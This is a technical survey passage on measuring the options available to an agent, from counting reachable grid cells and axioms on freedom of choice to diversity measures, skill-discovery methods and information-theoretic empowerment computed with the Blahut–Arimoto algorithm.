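# Measuring the options open to an AI agent and detecting their loss

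## What counts as an option for an agent

An agent's option space is the set of things it could do or bring about in a given situation. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program, a language model or an animal. Researchers in several fields have tried to measure how large this set is and whether it is growing or shrinking. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes "mobility", the number of distinct actions a player can select in a given position, as a powerful rule of thumb in games such as Othello. It also treats the money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social rank and the sugar around a bacterium as indicators of how many options the person, chimpanzee or bacterium has. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) starts from the observation that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

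The intuition is easy to share, but putting a number on it requires deciding what counts as one option. The size of the option space depends on that decision, sometimes enormously.

### States, actions and policies

Most of this work takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to the field, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment and an observation as a partial description. In each state the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a next state. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action. If every action has exactly one result, the environment is deterministic. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The resulting sequence of states and actions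 is a trajectory, and the horizon is the number of steps one looks ahead.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, writes the probability of a trajectory as a product. Leaving rewards aside, it runs:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Here s₀ is the starting state, each π term is the policy's probability of an action, and each remaining p term is the environment's probability of the next state. The formula separates the agent's contribution from the environment's. If the trajectories change, the starting state, the policy or the transitions must have changed.

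The word "option" can mislead because it also has a technical sense in reinforcement learning. *Affordance as general value function* (2020) describes an option in this sense as a set of states in which a behaviour can begin, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. "Walk to the door" would be an example. "Skill" is a better name for this, and it leaves "option" free to mean anything the agent could do or bring about.

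### One grid, several answers

In a simple example, an agent occupies one cell of a five-by-five grid. At each step it can stay or move one cell north, east, south or west. Walls surround the grid, and a move against a wall leaves the agent where it is. Salge and colleagues describe a maze with the same five actions, which was the first setting researchers used to illustrate empowerment (a measure, in bits, of how much control an agent could have over what happens next). Researchers still use such grids, and *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a five-by-five one with boxes to push, where an invalid move also changes nothing.

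The number of options the agent has depends on what counts as an option. If an option is a single action, the agent has five in every cell. If an option is a sequence of actions, it has 5ⁿ over n steps, or 25 over two steps, also in every cell. If an option is an outcome, meaning a cell the agent can be in after two steps, it has 13 at the centre (its own cell, the four neighbours and eight cells beyond them) but only 6 in a corner. There are fewer outcomes than sequences because many sequences end in the same cell. North then east leads to the same cell as east then north, and in a corner many of the 25 sequences include moves into walls.

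The count of five actions in every cell depends on a convention. A designer could remove blocked moves from the list, leaving three actions in a corner, although the agent could still reach the same cells. Both conventions are in use. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps one set of actions throughout, lets the agent try any of them, and treats invalid ones as impossible or without feedback. It also adds a "no-action" action for situations in which the agent can do nothing. In *What can I do here?*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) note that learning algorithms usually assume all actions are always available. They instead use affordances, the psychologist J. J. Gibson's word for what a situation enables an agent to do. The choice may matter little in a plain grid. According to *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022),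 empowerment should give similar predictions either way, because more available actions lead to more distinct next states. That reasoning would fail wherever many permitted actions have the same effect.

An agent may be able to use far fewer actions than are listed for it, so the number of options it has depends on which actions are counted. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a network of 11 hosts, with a catalogue of 1,034 distinct actions. At each step, the attacker can use only the actions whose targets it already knows and whose connections the firewall rules allow. The paper assumes an average of 10 to 100 valid actions per state but does not measure it.

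Counting whole policies gives far larger numbers. A rule that assigns one of five actions to each of the 25 cells can take 5²⁵ forms, about 3 × 10¹⁷. If the rule may also depend on what has happened so far, the count grows faster still. For an agent that sees only part of the world, *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives the number of policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of histories the agent could have when it acts. This is doubly exponential in the horizon. Over two steps on the grid, an agent that sees nothing has six such histories (the empty one, and one for each first action), hence 5⁶ or 15,625 policies. If it can see which of the 25 cells it is in, the formula allows 126 histories and 5¹²⁶ policies, a number with 89 digits. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) makes the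 general point that an agent with more information about the state has more strategies open to it. On this grid, though, the extra policies don't let the agent reach any more cells. Most of the 126 histories could never occur, and since moves never fail, all the policies together lead to the same 13 cells.

Observing before each move matters when moves can go wrong. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) includes a "dangerous" grid in which a safe corridor runs beside an open square laid out like a chessboard. The two colours of cell permit different moves, a wrong move leaves the agent stuck for a long time, and a permitted move sometimes fails to happen. An agent that commits to a sequence in advance cannot know which colour it will be on by the second or third move, but one that looks before each move can cross safely. If one measures control by fixed sequences, the square offers very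 little of it and the corridor is the better place to be. With policies that react to what the agent observes, the agent in the experiment learned to move about inside the square.

Policies can also be sorted by what they lead to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines theorems on power-seeking by Turner and colleagues, who work with the discounted visit distribution, which measures how often a policy takes the agent through each state, with later visits counting for less. Two policies that differ only in cells the agent never enters then count as one option. One state offers more options than another if its set of distributions contains the other's, or would contain it after a relabelling of states. Because the distribution depends on the route as well as the destination, north-then-east and east-then-north are once again two options.

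Researchers have not settled on one unit for counting options. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, note that even in work on empowerment, "behaviour" has meant the next action, a sequence of actions, or a policy that reacts to what the agent sees. They choose the last because it is closest to what a trained agent can do. There is probably no correct unit. Counting destinations suits someone who wants to know whether a delivery robot can still reach every ward of a hospital, while counting routes suits someone worried about blocked corridors. The count also depends on the horizon and on how states are described. With a horizon of eight steps, for example, the agent can reach all 25 cells from the corner as well as from the centre.

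### Available, executable and exercised options

Suppose the grid has a second room behind a door. If the door is locked and the agent has no key, going through is not available, because the environment does not permit it. If the door is unlocked but has a handle the agent cannot work, going through is available but not executable, because the agent cannot reliably do it. If the agent opens the door without trouble whenever someone tests it but never goes through in its ordinary work, going through is executable but not exercised.

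Political philosophers draw much the same distinction for people. *The Capability Approach* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one citizen who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport, and another who could easily vote but chooses not to. The encyclopedia's entry *Abilities* (2010) adds a case that the door examples do not cover. A trained tennis player at the service line with ball and racquet "has serving as an option", while a player with the same training who is miles from any court has the general ability but not the option. A robot that someone has locked out may likewise still know how to work the handle. Unlocking the door immediately restores its executable option, unless it has lost that skill.

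Counting an agent's options requires a threshold for "reliably", such as success in nine out of ten attempts. It also requires deciding what belongs to the agent, because the line between available and executable options depends on that. Klyubin and colleagues imagine removing the agent's controller and studying its body, the "empty shell" that remains. Under this division, a gripper too weak for the handle reduces the agent's options, but a controller that has never learned to use the gripper does not.

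Apart from flukes, everything the agent does is something it can do, and everything it can do is something the environment permits. But one of these three sets can shrink without the others shrinking. The table gives the number of cells in which the agent can end, or does end over many trials, after two steps from the centre of the original grid.

| Situation | Available | Executable | Exercised |
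|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks its moves at random | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| As above, with an obstacle in the cell to the west | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| The agent loses the ability to move west, and otherwise moves at random | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| The agent can move west, but always moves east twice | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| An obstacle to the west, and an agent that cannot move west | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| An obstacle to the west, and an agent that always moves east twice | 11 | 11 | 1 |

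A comparison of the third and fifth rows shows that the obstacle removes two cells from what the environment offers without changing the counts for the agent's abilities or behaviour. The fourth row has the largest fall in the table, from 13 to 1, though the agent could use the other twelve cells again at the next step. Someone who has only a log of where the agent went sees only the last column, so they cannot tell a habit from an injury.

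Published measures can mix the columns. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) defines an agent's "discrete choice" as the number of states it can reach within a given number of steps, as in the first column, but counts only states that the agent's own policy reaches with some positive probability. The habitual agent in the fourth row would therefore score 1 even with every path open. The definition suits the paper's purpose, which is to train a helper that learns about another agent only by watching it. When the measure was checked on a grid, the watched agent moved at random so that the scores reflected the layout. In another scenario, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch, so the other agent's available options change with the helper's position, though nothing in that agent has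 changed.

### Reasons to measure options

One reason to measure agents' options is to compare agents. Salge and colleagues imagine returning to a population of digital organisms after several generations and asking whether a new sensor has given them more control over their surroundings. A task score could not show this if the organisms had no task in common.

A measure can also guide training. Ji and colleagues trained one policy to acquire many skills, estimated from those skills how much control each state offers, and rewarded a second policy for moving to states where the estimate was high. In Crafter, an open-ended survival game, the resulting agents built houses at night when enemies appeared, and made and used tools. This result depended on the researchers' decision to count only control over the agent's inventory. If they had also counted control over health and hunger, the measure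 would have rewarded undesirable skills, such as lowering the agent's own health.

Some acts cannot be undone. In reinforcement learning, an absorbing state is one that leads only back to itself, and Salge and colleagues regard an agent whose empowerment has vanished as effectively dead. To recognise an irreversible act, one has to check which states the agent can still return to, because the size of the drop in options is a poor guide. Walking from the centre of the grid to a corner cuts the two-step count from 13 to 6, but four moves restore it, whereas stepping into a pit with no exit cuts the count to 1 permanently.

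Ordinary evaluation is most likely to miss the last reason. If a goal lies one cell north and one cell east of the centre, two shortest routes lead to it, and an agent that uses both scores the same as an agent that uses one. More generally, OpenAI states that several actions may tie as optimal, and that there is always an optimal policy that picks the same one every time. The score therefore gives the agent no reason to keep the second route. If an obstacle later blocks the first, the agent's performance depends on whether it has merely stopped using the second or can no longer execute it. Similarly, when a program marks a language model's mathematics answers right or wrong, ten correct answers earn the same marks whether they follow ten methods or one.

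A smaller option space is not in itself a fault. Khetarpal and colleagues reduce the number of actions an agent considers to speed up planning, and much of training teaches an agent to stop doing useless things. Measurement can show that options have been lost, but whether the loss matters is a separate judgement that depends on which options they were.

An evaluator should first define the option as a cell, a route or a policy, and specify whether it must be available, executable or exercised. The next steps are to choose a measure that suits the definition and to fix the reference, which on the grid means at least the starting cell, the horizon and the description of states. The evaluator should then track the measure over time without changing any of these, and only then attribute a fall to the agent, its surroundings or the measurement. An evaluator who skips the earlier steps may see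 the measure fall from 13 to 6 and report a damaged agent when the agent has only moved into the corner.

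## Counting actions, reachable states and distinct behaviours

Counting is the most direct way to measure an option space. It doesn't require knowing how good each option is, so it is useful when nobody knows what the agent will want. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) reviews how economists rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. In one example, Jill's favourite occupation is civil engineering. On the traditional economic view, having other jobs open to her makes no difference, because she would choose engineering anyway. Economists who think the other jobs matter need a way to measure how much they add.

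Few people would say that adding options to a set reduces the freedom it offers. But in most pairs of sets, neither set contains the other. Counting the options allows a comparison of any two finite sets, and a theorem from 1990 shows that, under certain assumptions, it is the only method that does.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three axioms for such a ranking. For opportunity sets A and B, A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

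- Indifference: {x} ~ {y}. Any single option offers as much freedom as any other single option.
- Monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Independence: A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}, where x belongs to neither set. Adding the same new option to both sets, or taking it away again, never changes their order.

The only ranking that satisfies all three is the ranking by number of options. Foster gives the full proof. For any four options a, b, c and d, {a} ~ {b}, so adding c to both gives {a, c} ~ {b, c}. Similarly, {c} ~ {d}, so adding b to both gives {b, c} ~ {b, d}. Therefore {a, c} ~ {b, d}, even though these sets share no options. Repeating the step one option at a time shows that all sets of the same size tie. Monotonicity and independence also ensure that adding an option always makes a set rank higher. For example, {a, b} ≻ {a}, so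 {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}. If two sets differ in size, removing options from the larger one until the sizes match leaves a set that ties with the smaller one. The full set ranks above this trimmed set, so it also ranks above the smaller one.

Counting reachable cells on the five-by-five grid therefore gives an agent at the centre, which can reach 13 cells within two steps, a higher score than an agent that can reach only six, even if one of those six holds the only battery charger.

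Foster then relaxes the axioms to see which one is responsible for the result. If an extra option is only required not to reduce freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all sets tie. If, also, adding an option to both sets must preserve their order but removing one need not, the only other rankings this allows are counts with a ceiling. With a ceiling of three, three options are as good as three hundred. Foster concludes that the key axiom is indifference, which treats all single options as equal. This seems right, because treating them as equal discards everything about them except their number.

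Pattanaik and Xu treated their result as a warning. In their summary, they call counting a "naive principle", and according to *On Preference, Freedom and Diversity* (Peragine and Romero-Medina, 2001), they regarded the rule as trivial. They blamed the independence axiom because it ignores how similar the options are. The economist Amartya Sen blamed the attempt to separate freedom from what people prefer. Foster argues that the theorem describes what an evaluator can do with very little information. If the options really are indistinguishable, the evaluator can do little more than count them, but one who knows how they differ has no good reason to accept the indifference axiom.

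### Trains, cars and near-duplicates

Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, give an example of what is wrong with independence. Suppose that a traveller who can only drive a blue car is as free as one who can only take the train. If both are also offered a red car, independence implies that they are still equally free, even though the first can choose only between two colours of car and the second can choose between a car and a train. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, make the same objection with ten ways of walking to work, which arguably offer less diversity than one way of walking and one way of cycling.

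*Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) describes a fix that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. An evaluator first decides whether the options in each pair are similar, then divides the set into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another, and counts the groups. The two cars form one group, while the train and the red car form two. The red car therefore adds no group for the driver of the blue car but adds one for the train passenger, which violates independence.

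This rule has its own axiomatic basis. It keeps the indifference axiom but makes monotonicity depend on similarity, so adding an option to a set of mutually similar options increases diversity only if the new option is dissimilar to at least one of them. A restricted rule about merging sets replaces independence.

Options can't always be sorted neatly into groups by similarity. A slow walk may resemble a moderate walk, and a moderate walk may resemble a brisk one, while the slow and brisk walks differ. The moderate walk can then be grouped with either of the others, but all three can't share a group. There are two groups with or without the moderate walk, so counting groups would not reveal that an agent had lost it.

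Bervoets and Gravel object that a yes-or-no judgement of similarity is too crude. Their alternative requires only a ranking of pairs of options from most to least dissimilar, and compares sets by the most dissimilar pair in each. They acknowledge the odd result that walking and the train together offer as much diversity as walking, the train, a bicycle and a car.

Bossert and colleagues also describe a measure that uses numerical distances. It finds the option closest to the rest of the set, records the distance to its nearest neighbour, removes it, and repeats until one option is left. The score is the sum of the recorded distances. The table applies three of these rules to the travel example, assuming a distance of 1 between the two cars and 10 between either car and the train.

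| Options | Number of options | Fewest groups | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue car, red car | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Train, red car | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Train, blue car, red car | 3 | 2 | 11 |

If the measure uses distances between options, the second car adds a small amount instead of a whole option or nothing. But the evaluator must then justify ratios, such as a train being ten times as different from a car as a red car is from a blue one. Bervoets and Gravel doubt that biologists could agree on such ratios even for animal species. Methods that use a full table of similarities appear again in the section on the volume and spread of policies.

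Infinite sets cause a separate problem, which Fayard and colleagues list among their objections to counting. A robot joint that turns through 90 degrees and one that turns through 180 degrees can both stop at infinitely many angles. To count them, an evaluator must first divide the range into intervals, which amounts to deciding which angles are similar.

### Counting the states an agent reaches

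Researchers who count options for learning agents usually count outcomes instead of actions, so different routes to one cell no longer count separately. Franzmeyer and colleagues write their "discrete choice" as

DCₙ(s) = |range(Sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ = s)|

where Sₜ₊ₙ is the agent's state n steps after it leaves s, and the range is the set of states to which its own policy may lead. In a large environment this number is hard to compute. It also discards the probabilities, so a state that the agent enters once in a million trials counts as much as one it enters half the time.

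Their "entropic choice" keeps the probabilities:

ECₙ(s) = −Σ p(s′) log p(s′)

The sum runs over the possible states s′ after n steps. The result is the Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's state is. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the discrete count, and it equals that logarithm only if all the states are equally likely. Researchers can estimate entropy from a sample of trajectories, but the estimate depends on the sample size.

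The grid shows how far the two measures can differ. The table covers two steps from the starting cell. The habitual agent goes east on both steps in 99 trials out of 100 and moves at random in the remaining trial.

| Agent | Discrete choice | Entropic choice (bits) | Equally likely cells with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves from the centre | 13 | 3.54 | 11.6 |
| Random moves from a corner | 6 | 2.11 | 4.3 |
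| Habitual moves from the centre | 13 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

The corner looks worse by entropy than by count because a random agent there often bumps into walls and ends up where it started 44% of the time. The habitual agent has a full discrete count because of its rare random trials, but almost no entropy. Both numbers are correct, but entropy measures the options the agent uses, while the count comes closer to measuring what it can do, provided that its policy occasionally tries every action.

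Franzmeyer and colleagues simplify further with "immediate choice", the entropy of the agent's next action. This equals the entropy of the next state if every action leads to a different state. If the grid's action list includes blocked moves, that condition fails in the corner, where staying still and both moves into walls leave the agent in the same cell. A random agent then has an immediate choice of 2.32 bits in every cell, although its next state from the corner has an entropy of only 1.37 bits. In their own grids, agents can choose to move only to free cells, which avoids this problem.

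The researchers first trained the other agent, which they call the leader, and froze its policy. They then trained the helper, which does not know the leader's goal, by rewarding it for how much choice the leader had, both immediately and in the future. The state of the environment includes the helper's own position, so a helper rewarded for variety in the overall state could earn reward by varying its own movements. To prevent this, the researchers calculated the leader's entropy with the helper's actions held fixed.

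In the grid where a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch, the helper learned to stand there when the measure covered many future steps and gave future choice a high weight. With short horizons and little weight on the future, the helper did nothing useful and the leader never reached its apple. The discrete and entropic measures led to the same behaviour. With an earlier method based on empowerment, the helper opened the door at a horizon of three steps but not at one or twelve.

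In a second grid, the leader could reach the apple at the end of a narrow passage without help. With a short horizon and a high weight on the future, the helper blocked the entrance. A dead end offers few next states, so keeping the leader out of it raised the leader's measured choice while making its goal unreachable. A longer horizon fixed the problem in this grid but would not in general, because counting states gives no extra weight to the state with the apple.

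The researchers also tested immediate choice in two larger games. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55.3% of its maximum and its normalised reward was 94.3%, compared with 19.1% and 4.0% with a random partner. A helper trained only on the leader's choice eventually did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the leader's choice learned to shield it from its pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers were trained on its reward. The researchers suggest that this is because choice gives feedback at every step, whereas the reward changes only when a pursuer catches the leader.

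These results support choice as a training signal in games where being stuck is usually bad. They are weaker evidence that a helper could learn the signal just by watching, because in both larger games the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy to keep estimation errors out of the comparison.

### Filled cells and distinct policies

A list of reachable states leaves out how the agent reaches them. Two robots may cross the same floor, one by hopping and the other by crawling. To count distinct behaviours, researchers choose a behaviour descriptor, which is the set of features they use to judge whether two behaviours are the same. For a legged robot, the descriptor might be the share of time each foot spends on the ground.

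MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune published in 2015, divides the space of descriptors into cells and tries to fill them. It picks a stored policy, alters it at random, runs the result and finds the cell that matches the new behaviour. It stores the new policy there if the cell is empty or if the new policy is better than the one already in it. The stored policies form an archive, and the archive's coverage is the share of cells that hold a policy. With two feet and ten intervals for each, the archive has 100 cells, so 60 filled cells give a coverage of 60%.

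Behaviours that fall in the same cell count as one, so ten slightly different hops may add only one to the total. Two almost identical hops count separately if they fall on either side of a cell boundary, so the result depends on the cell size and the bounds of the archive. A cell may be empty because the behaviour is physically impossible or because the search has not found it yet. In a noisy environment, a policy can also enter the archive after one lucky run and never repeat the behaviour.

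A count says even less when the designer fixes it in advance. DIAYN, a method named after *Diversity Is All You Need*, a 2018 paper by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, trains a chosen number of skills without any task. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the agent's state and guesses which skill is running. Each skill earns

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill z in state s, and p(z) is the chance of picking that skill at random. With 50 equally likely skills and a discriminator that is always right, the reward is log 50, the highest this formula allows.

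Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, is a common test for such methods. The formula does not require the cheetah to run, so fifty recognisable poses would earn the full log 50, even if an untrained cheetah falls into some of them by itself. DIAYN adds a bonus for random actions, but a cheetah can earn it by twitching its legs while lying on its back, and still be easy to recognise. The number 50 therefore reflects how the experiment was set up. To count the agent's useful skills, an auditor would have to run each skill, discard the poses that need no training, and check whether the agent can produce each remaining behaviour on request from different starting positions.

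Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, build a check against random behaviour into their count. In their system, language models write reward functions and a separate policy learns to maximise each one. The system then scores every policy under every reward function in the population. To count at all, a policy must satisfy

(own score − mean random score) / standard deviation of random scores > 0.5

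where all the scores come from the policy's own reward function. The system also rescales the scores under each reward function to run from 0 to 1, so that every policy has a profile of scores between 0 and 1. It rounds these to one decimal place and counts policies with identical profiles once.

This excludes policies that have learned nothing, but the threshold is low. If the random scores follow a bell curve, nearly a third of single random runs would pass it. Rounding is also partly arbitrary, since scores of 0.44 and 0.46 round to different values while 0.36 and 0.44 round to the same one. A difference under any one reward function is enough to separate two policies, so a larger population of reward functions gives small differences more chances to do so.

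In three of four environments, the full system accumulated more distinct policies than either of two simpler versions, though the counts varied widely between runs. In the fourth, Cart-Pole, a version without the planning model accumulated the most. Bolouri and colleagues warn that each version scores its policies with its own reward functions, so the profiles are not on the same scale. They also do not average the counts across environments, because the counts depend on population size and on how long evolution runs.

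Their follow-up test gives a better idea of how useful a repertoire is. They took 15 policies from each version and trained a controller to switch among them on ten new card-game tasks. After 10,000 episodes, the controller using policies from the full system won 61.7% of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for twice as long, against 53.3% and 46.7% for the simpler versions. Ten tasks and three runs make 30 comparisons per version, so the top two differ by only two or three comparisons. Still, counting policies would have shown no difference between the libraries, since each held 15.

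The number of policies can fall without the agent losing ability, as happened in one of the card-game runs. A policy trained on an arithmetic objective also did well under several other reward functions, so it displaced the specialists for those rewards and the population shrank. The system lets a policy displace a specialist only if it scores higher on the specialist's own reward, so the agent could still score at least as well on all of those objectives, though it may have lost some of the ways of achieving them.

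### Three decisions behind every count

A count is most useful for comparing one agent's options at different times against a fixed list. If an obstacle reduces the reachable cells from 13 to 11, and all 11 were among the original 13, the agent has clearly lost options, whatever each cell is worth. If the agent has moved and some of the 11 cells are new, comparing 13 with 11 treats all cells as equally valuable and so relies on the indifference axiom. Evaluators should therefore record which options are available as well as how many.

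Anyone counting options also has to decide what makes two of them different. A commuter might count a red car and a blue car as one option, while a car dealer would count two. Bossert and colleagues suggest basing similarity on objective judgement or social norms instead of one person's opinion. For an artificial agent, evaluators can usually decide based on the purpose of the count. A safety team counting escape routes from a burning room should treat two routes through the same door as one, because blocking that door would close both. It is best to fix the rule before seeing any results, since dividing options more finely almost always raises the count.

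An evaluator must also decide how reliably an agent must achieve an outcome for it to count as an option. Discrete choice sets no minimum. The random agent at the centre of the grid ends up in each of the four farthest cells in a straight line only 4% of the time. A 5% threshold would cut its count from 13 to 9, although it could reach those four cells every time if it tried. A threshold on how often an agent happens to do something measures habit, so to count executable options, an evaluator has to ask the agent to produce each outcome and record how often it succeeds.

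Finally, evaluators must decide whether bad options count. A pit with no exit is one more reachable state, so adding it to the grid can raise an agent's score. Fayard and colleagues would exclude any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, such as hopping to work on one leg when walking is possible. Foster points out that whether extra options are harmless depends on who chooses. If an enemy chooses, an extra option can make things worse but not better. The same could apply to an agent that sometimes acts at random or that an attacker can manipulate. An evaluator who leaves the pit out of the count has to explain why it is bad, so the result depends on someone's goals as well as the number of options.

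## Measuring control over outcomes in bits

Counting the outcomes an agent can reliably bring about requires a threshold for reliability. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, provides a measure of control that doesn't require one. In this measure, the agent's actions are the message sent, the resulting state is the message received, and the agent's control is the amount of information about its actions that can be recovered from that state.

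### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose an agent has two buttons, one for a red lamp and one for a green lamp. It presses each half the time, and each button always lights its own lamp. Someone who sees only the lamps has one bit of uncertainty before each press, and the agent's choice settles it completely. The mutual information between the action and the outcome is then one bit. In general,

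I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where H(S′) is the entropy of the outcome and H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains, on average, once the action is known. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the first term is high when the agent can reach a diverse set of states, and that subtracting the second favours actions with predictable results. If the lamps flicker at random whatever the agent presses, both terms are one bit and the mutual information is zero. Entropy alone would give the agent credit for the flickering.

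Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the drop in uncertainty about the action from learning the outcome. An agent therefore has control to the extent that an observer could infer its action from the outcome. The learned estimators described below depend on this symmetry.

The result also depends on how often the agent presses each button. An agent that only ever presses red gets zero, because the outcome never varies. To measure what the buttons allow, information theorists use the channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities can give:

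C = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The "channel" is the table of probabilities p(s′ | a) that links actions to outcomes. Here are four versions of the lamps.

| What each button does | Outcomes that can occur | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always lights its own lamp | 2 | 1.00 |
| Lights its own lamp 90% of the time, otherwise the other lamp | 2 | 0.53 |
| Lights its own lamp 90% of the time, otherwise neither | 3 | 0.90 |
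| Lights a lamp at random | 2 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the agent does best by pressing each button half the time, so H(S′) is one bit. The uncertainty remaining after each press is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, and subtracting this from one bit leaves 0.53 bits of control. Both lamps are still reachable, so a count of reachable outcomes would show no loss.

The third row follows an example in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026). The buttons are no more reliable than in the second row, but a failure no longer looks like a success, so a lit lamp always identifies the button pressed. Anyone who reports a loss of reliability in bits should therefore say what a failure looks like.

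### Empowerment and reachable states

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's next n actions to what it then observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their definition, which in slightly simpler notation is

Eₙ = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ)

where Oₙ is the observation that follows the last action. Because of the maximum, the result describes the agent's situation and not its habits.

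In a deterministic world, the action sequence determines the outcome, so H(Oₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) is zero. That leaves only the entropy of the outcome, which is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. As Salge and colleagues note, empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. On the five-by-five grid, the 13 cells within two steps of the centre give log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, and the 6 cells within two steps of a corner give 2.58 bits.

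Because the scale is logarithmic, the loss in bits depends on the proportion of reachable states lost, and halving their number always removes exactly one bit. An agent that moves from the centre to the corner loses 1.12 bits, the same as if its reachable states fell from 13,000 to 6,000.

How the outcome is described affects the number of bits as much as it affects a count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole path as the outcome instead of the final state. From the centre of the grid, the agent can follow 25 different two-step paths, which gives 4.64 bits, compared with 3.70 for final states. With a sensor that reports only the agent's column, the figure would be 2.32. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice part of the definition by using a sensor that selects which parts of the state to include.

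That paper also adds noise to the observations. Without noise, an agent that could set a continuous quantity, such as a joint angle, to any value could send unlimited information through it, so its empowerment would be infinite. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) interprets capacity in such systems as the volume of final states the agent can reach, which the next section explains.

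### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The symmetry of the lamps makes it easy to see which action probabilities are best. In most environments it isn't obvious, and researchers find them with an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions and repeats three steps:

1. Work out how often each outcome occurs overall: q(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a), summed over the actions.
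2. For each action, work out how much its outcomes differ from that overall pattern: D(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / q(s′)], summed over the outcomes.
3. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power D(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

D(a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Probability shifts from actions that mostly duplicate others to actions with distinctive results. The average of D(a), weighted by p(a), is the current mutual information, which can't exceed the capacity. The largest D(a) can't be below the capacity, so the user can stop once the average and the largest D(a) are close.

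For a single step from the corner of the grid, three of the five actions leave the agent in place, so equal probabilities give only 1.37 bits. D(a) is 0.74 for each of those three actions and 2.32 for each of the two that move the agent. After one update, each of the two moves has a probability of one third, and the other three actions share the remaining third. The three possible outcomes are now equally likely, so the mutual information is at its maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. One update always reaches the maximum in a deterministic world.

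The calculation takes more rounds when outcomes are noisy. Suppose that "wait" leaves a door shut and "push" opens it half the time. Equal probabilities for the two actions give 0.311 bits of mutual information. After one round, the probability of waiting is 54% and the mutual information is 0.317 bits. The figures settle at 60% and 0.322 bits, where D(a) is the same for both actions. These probabilities are used only to measure control over the door, and an agent that wanted it open would push every time.

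The algorithm needs the full table of transition probabilities and a row for every action sequence. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each further step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions. Five actions over ten steps give almost 9.8 million sequences. An exact calculation is infeasible for a robot with continuous joints or an agent that types text.

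### Potential and effective empowerment

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential empowerment, the most control an agent could have from a state, from effective empowerment, the control that its actual behaviour exerts. Researchers often confuse the two. Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis and illustrate it with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A robot that seeks potential empowerment goes to the summit and stays there, because every way down is open from the top, while one that seeks effective empowerment heads down the hill, taking a different route for each of its skills.

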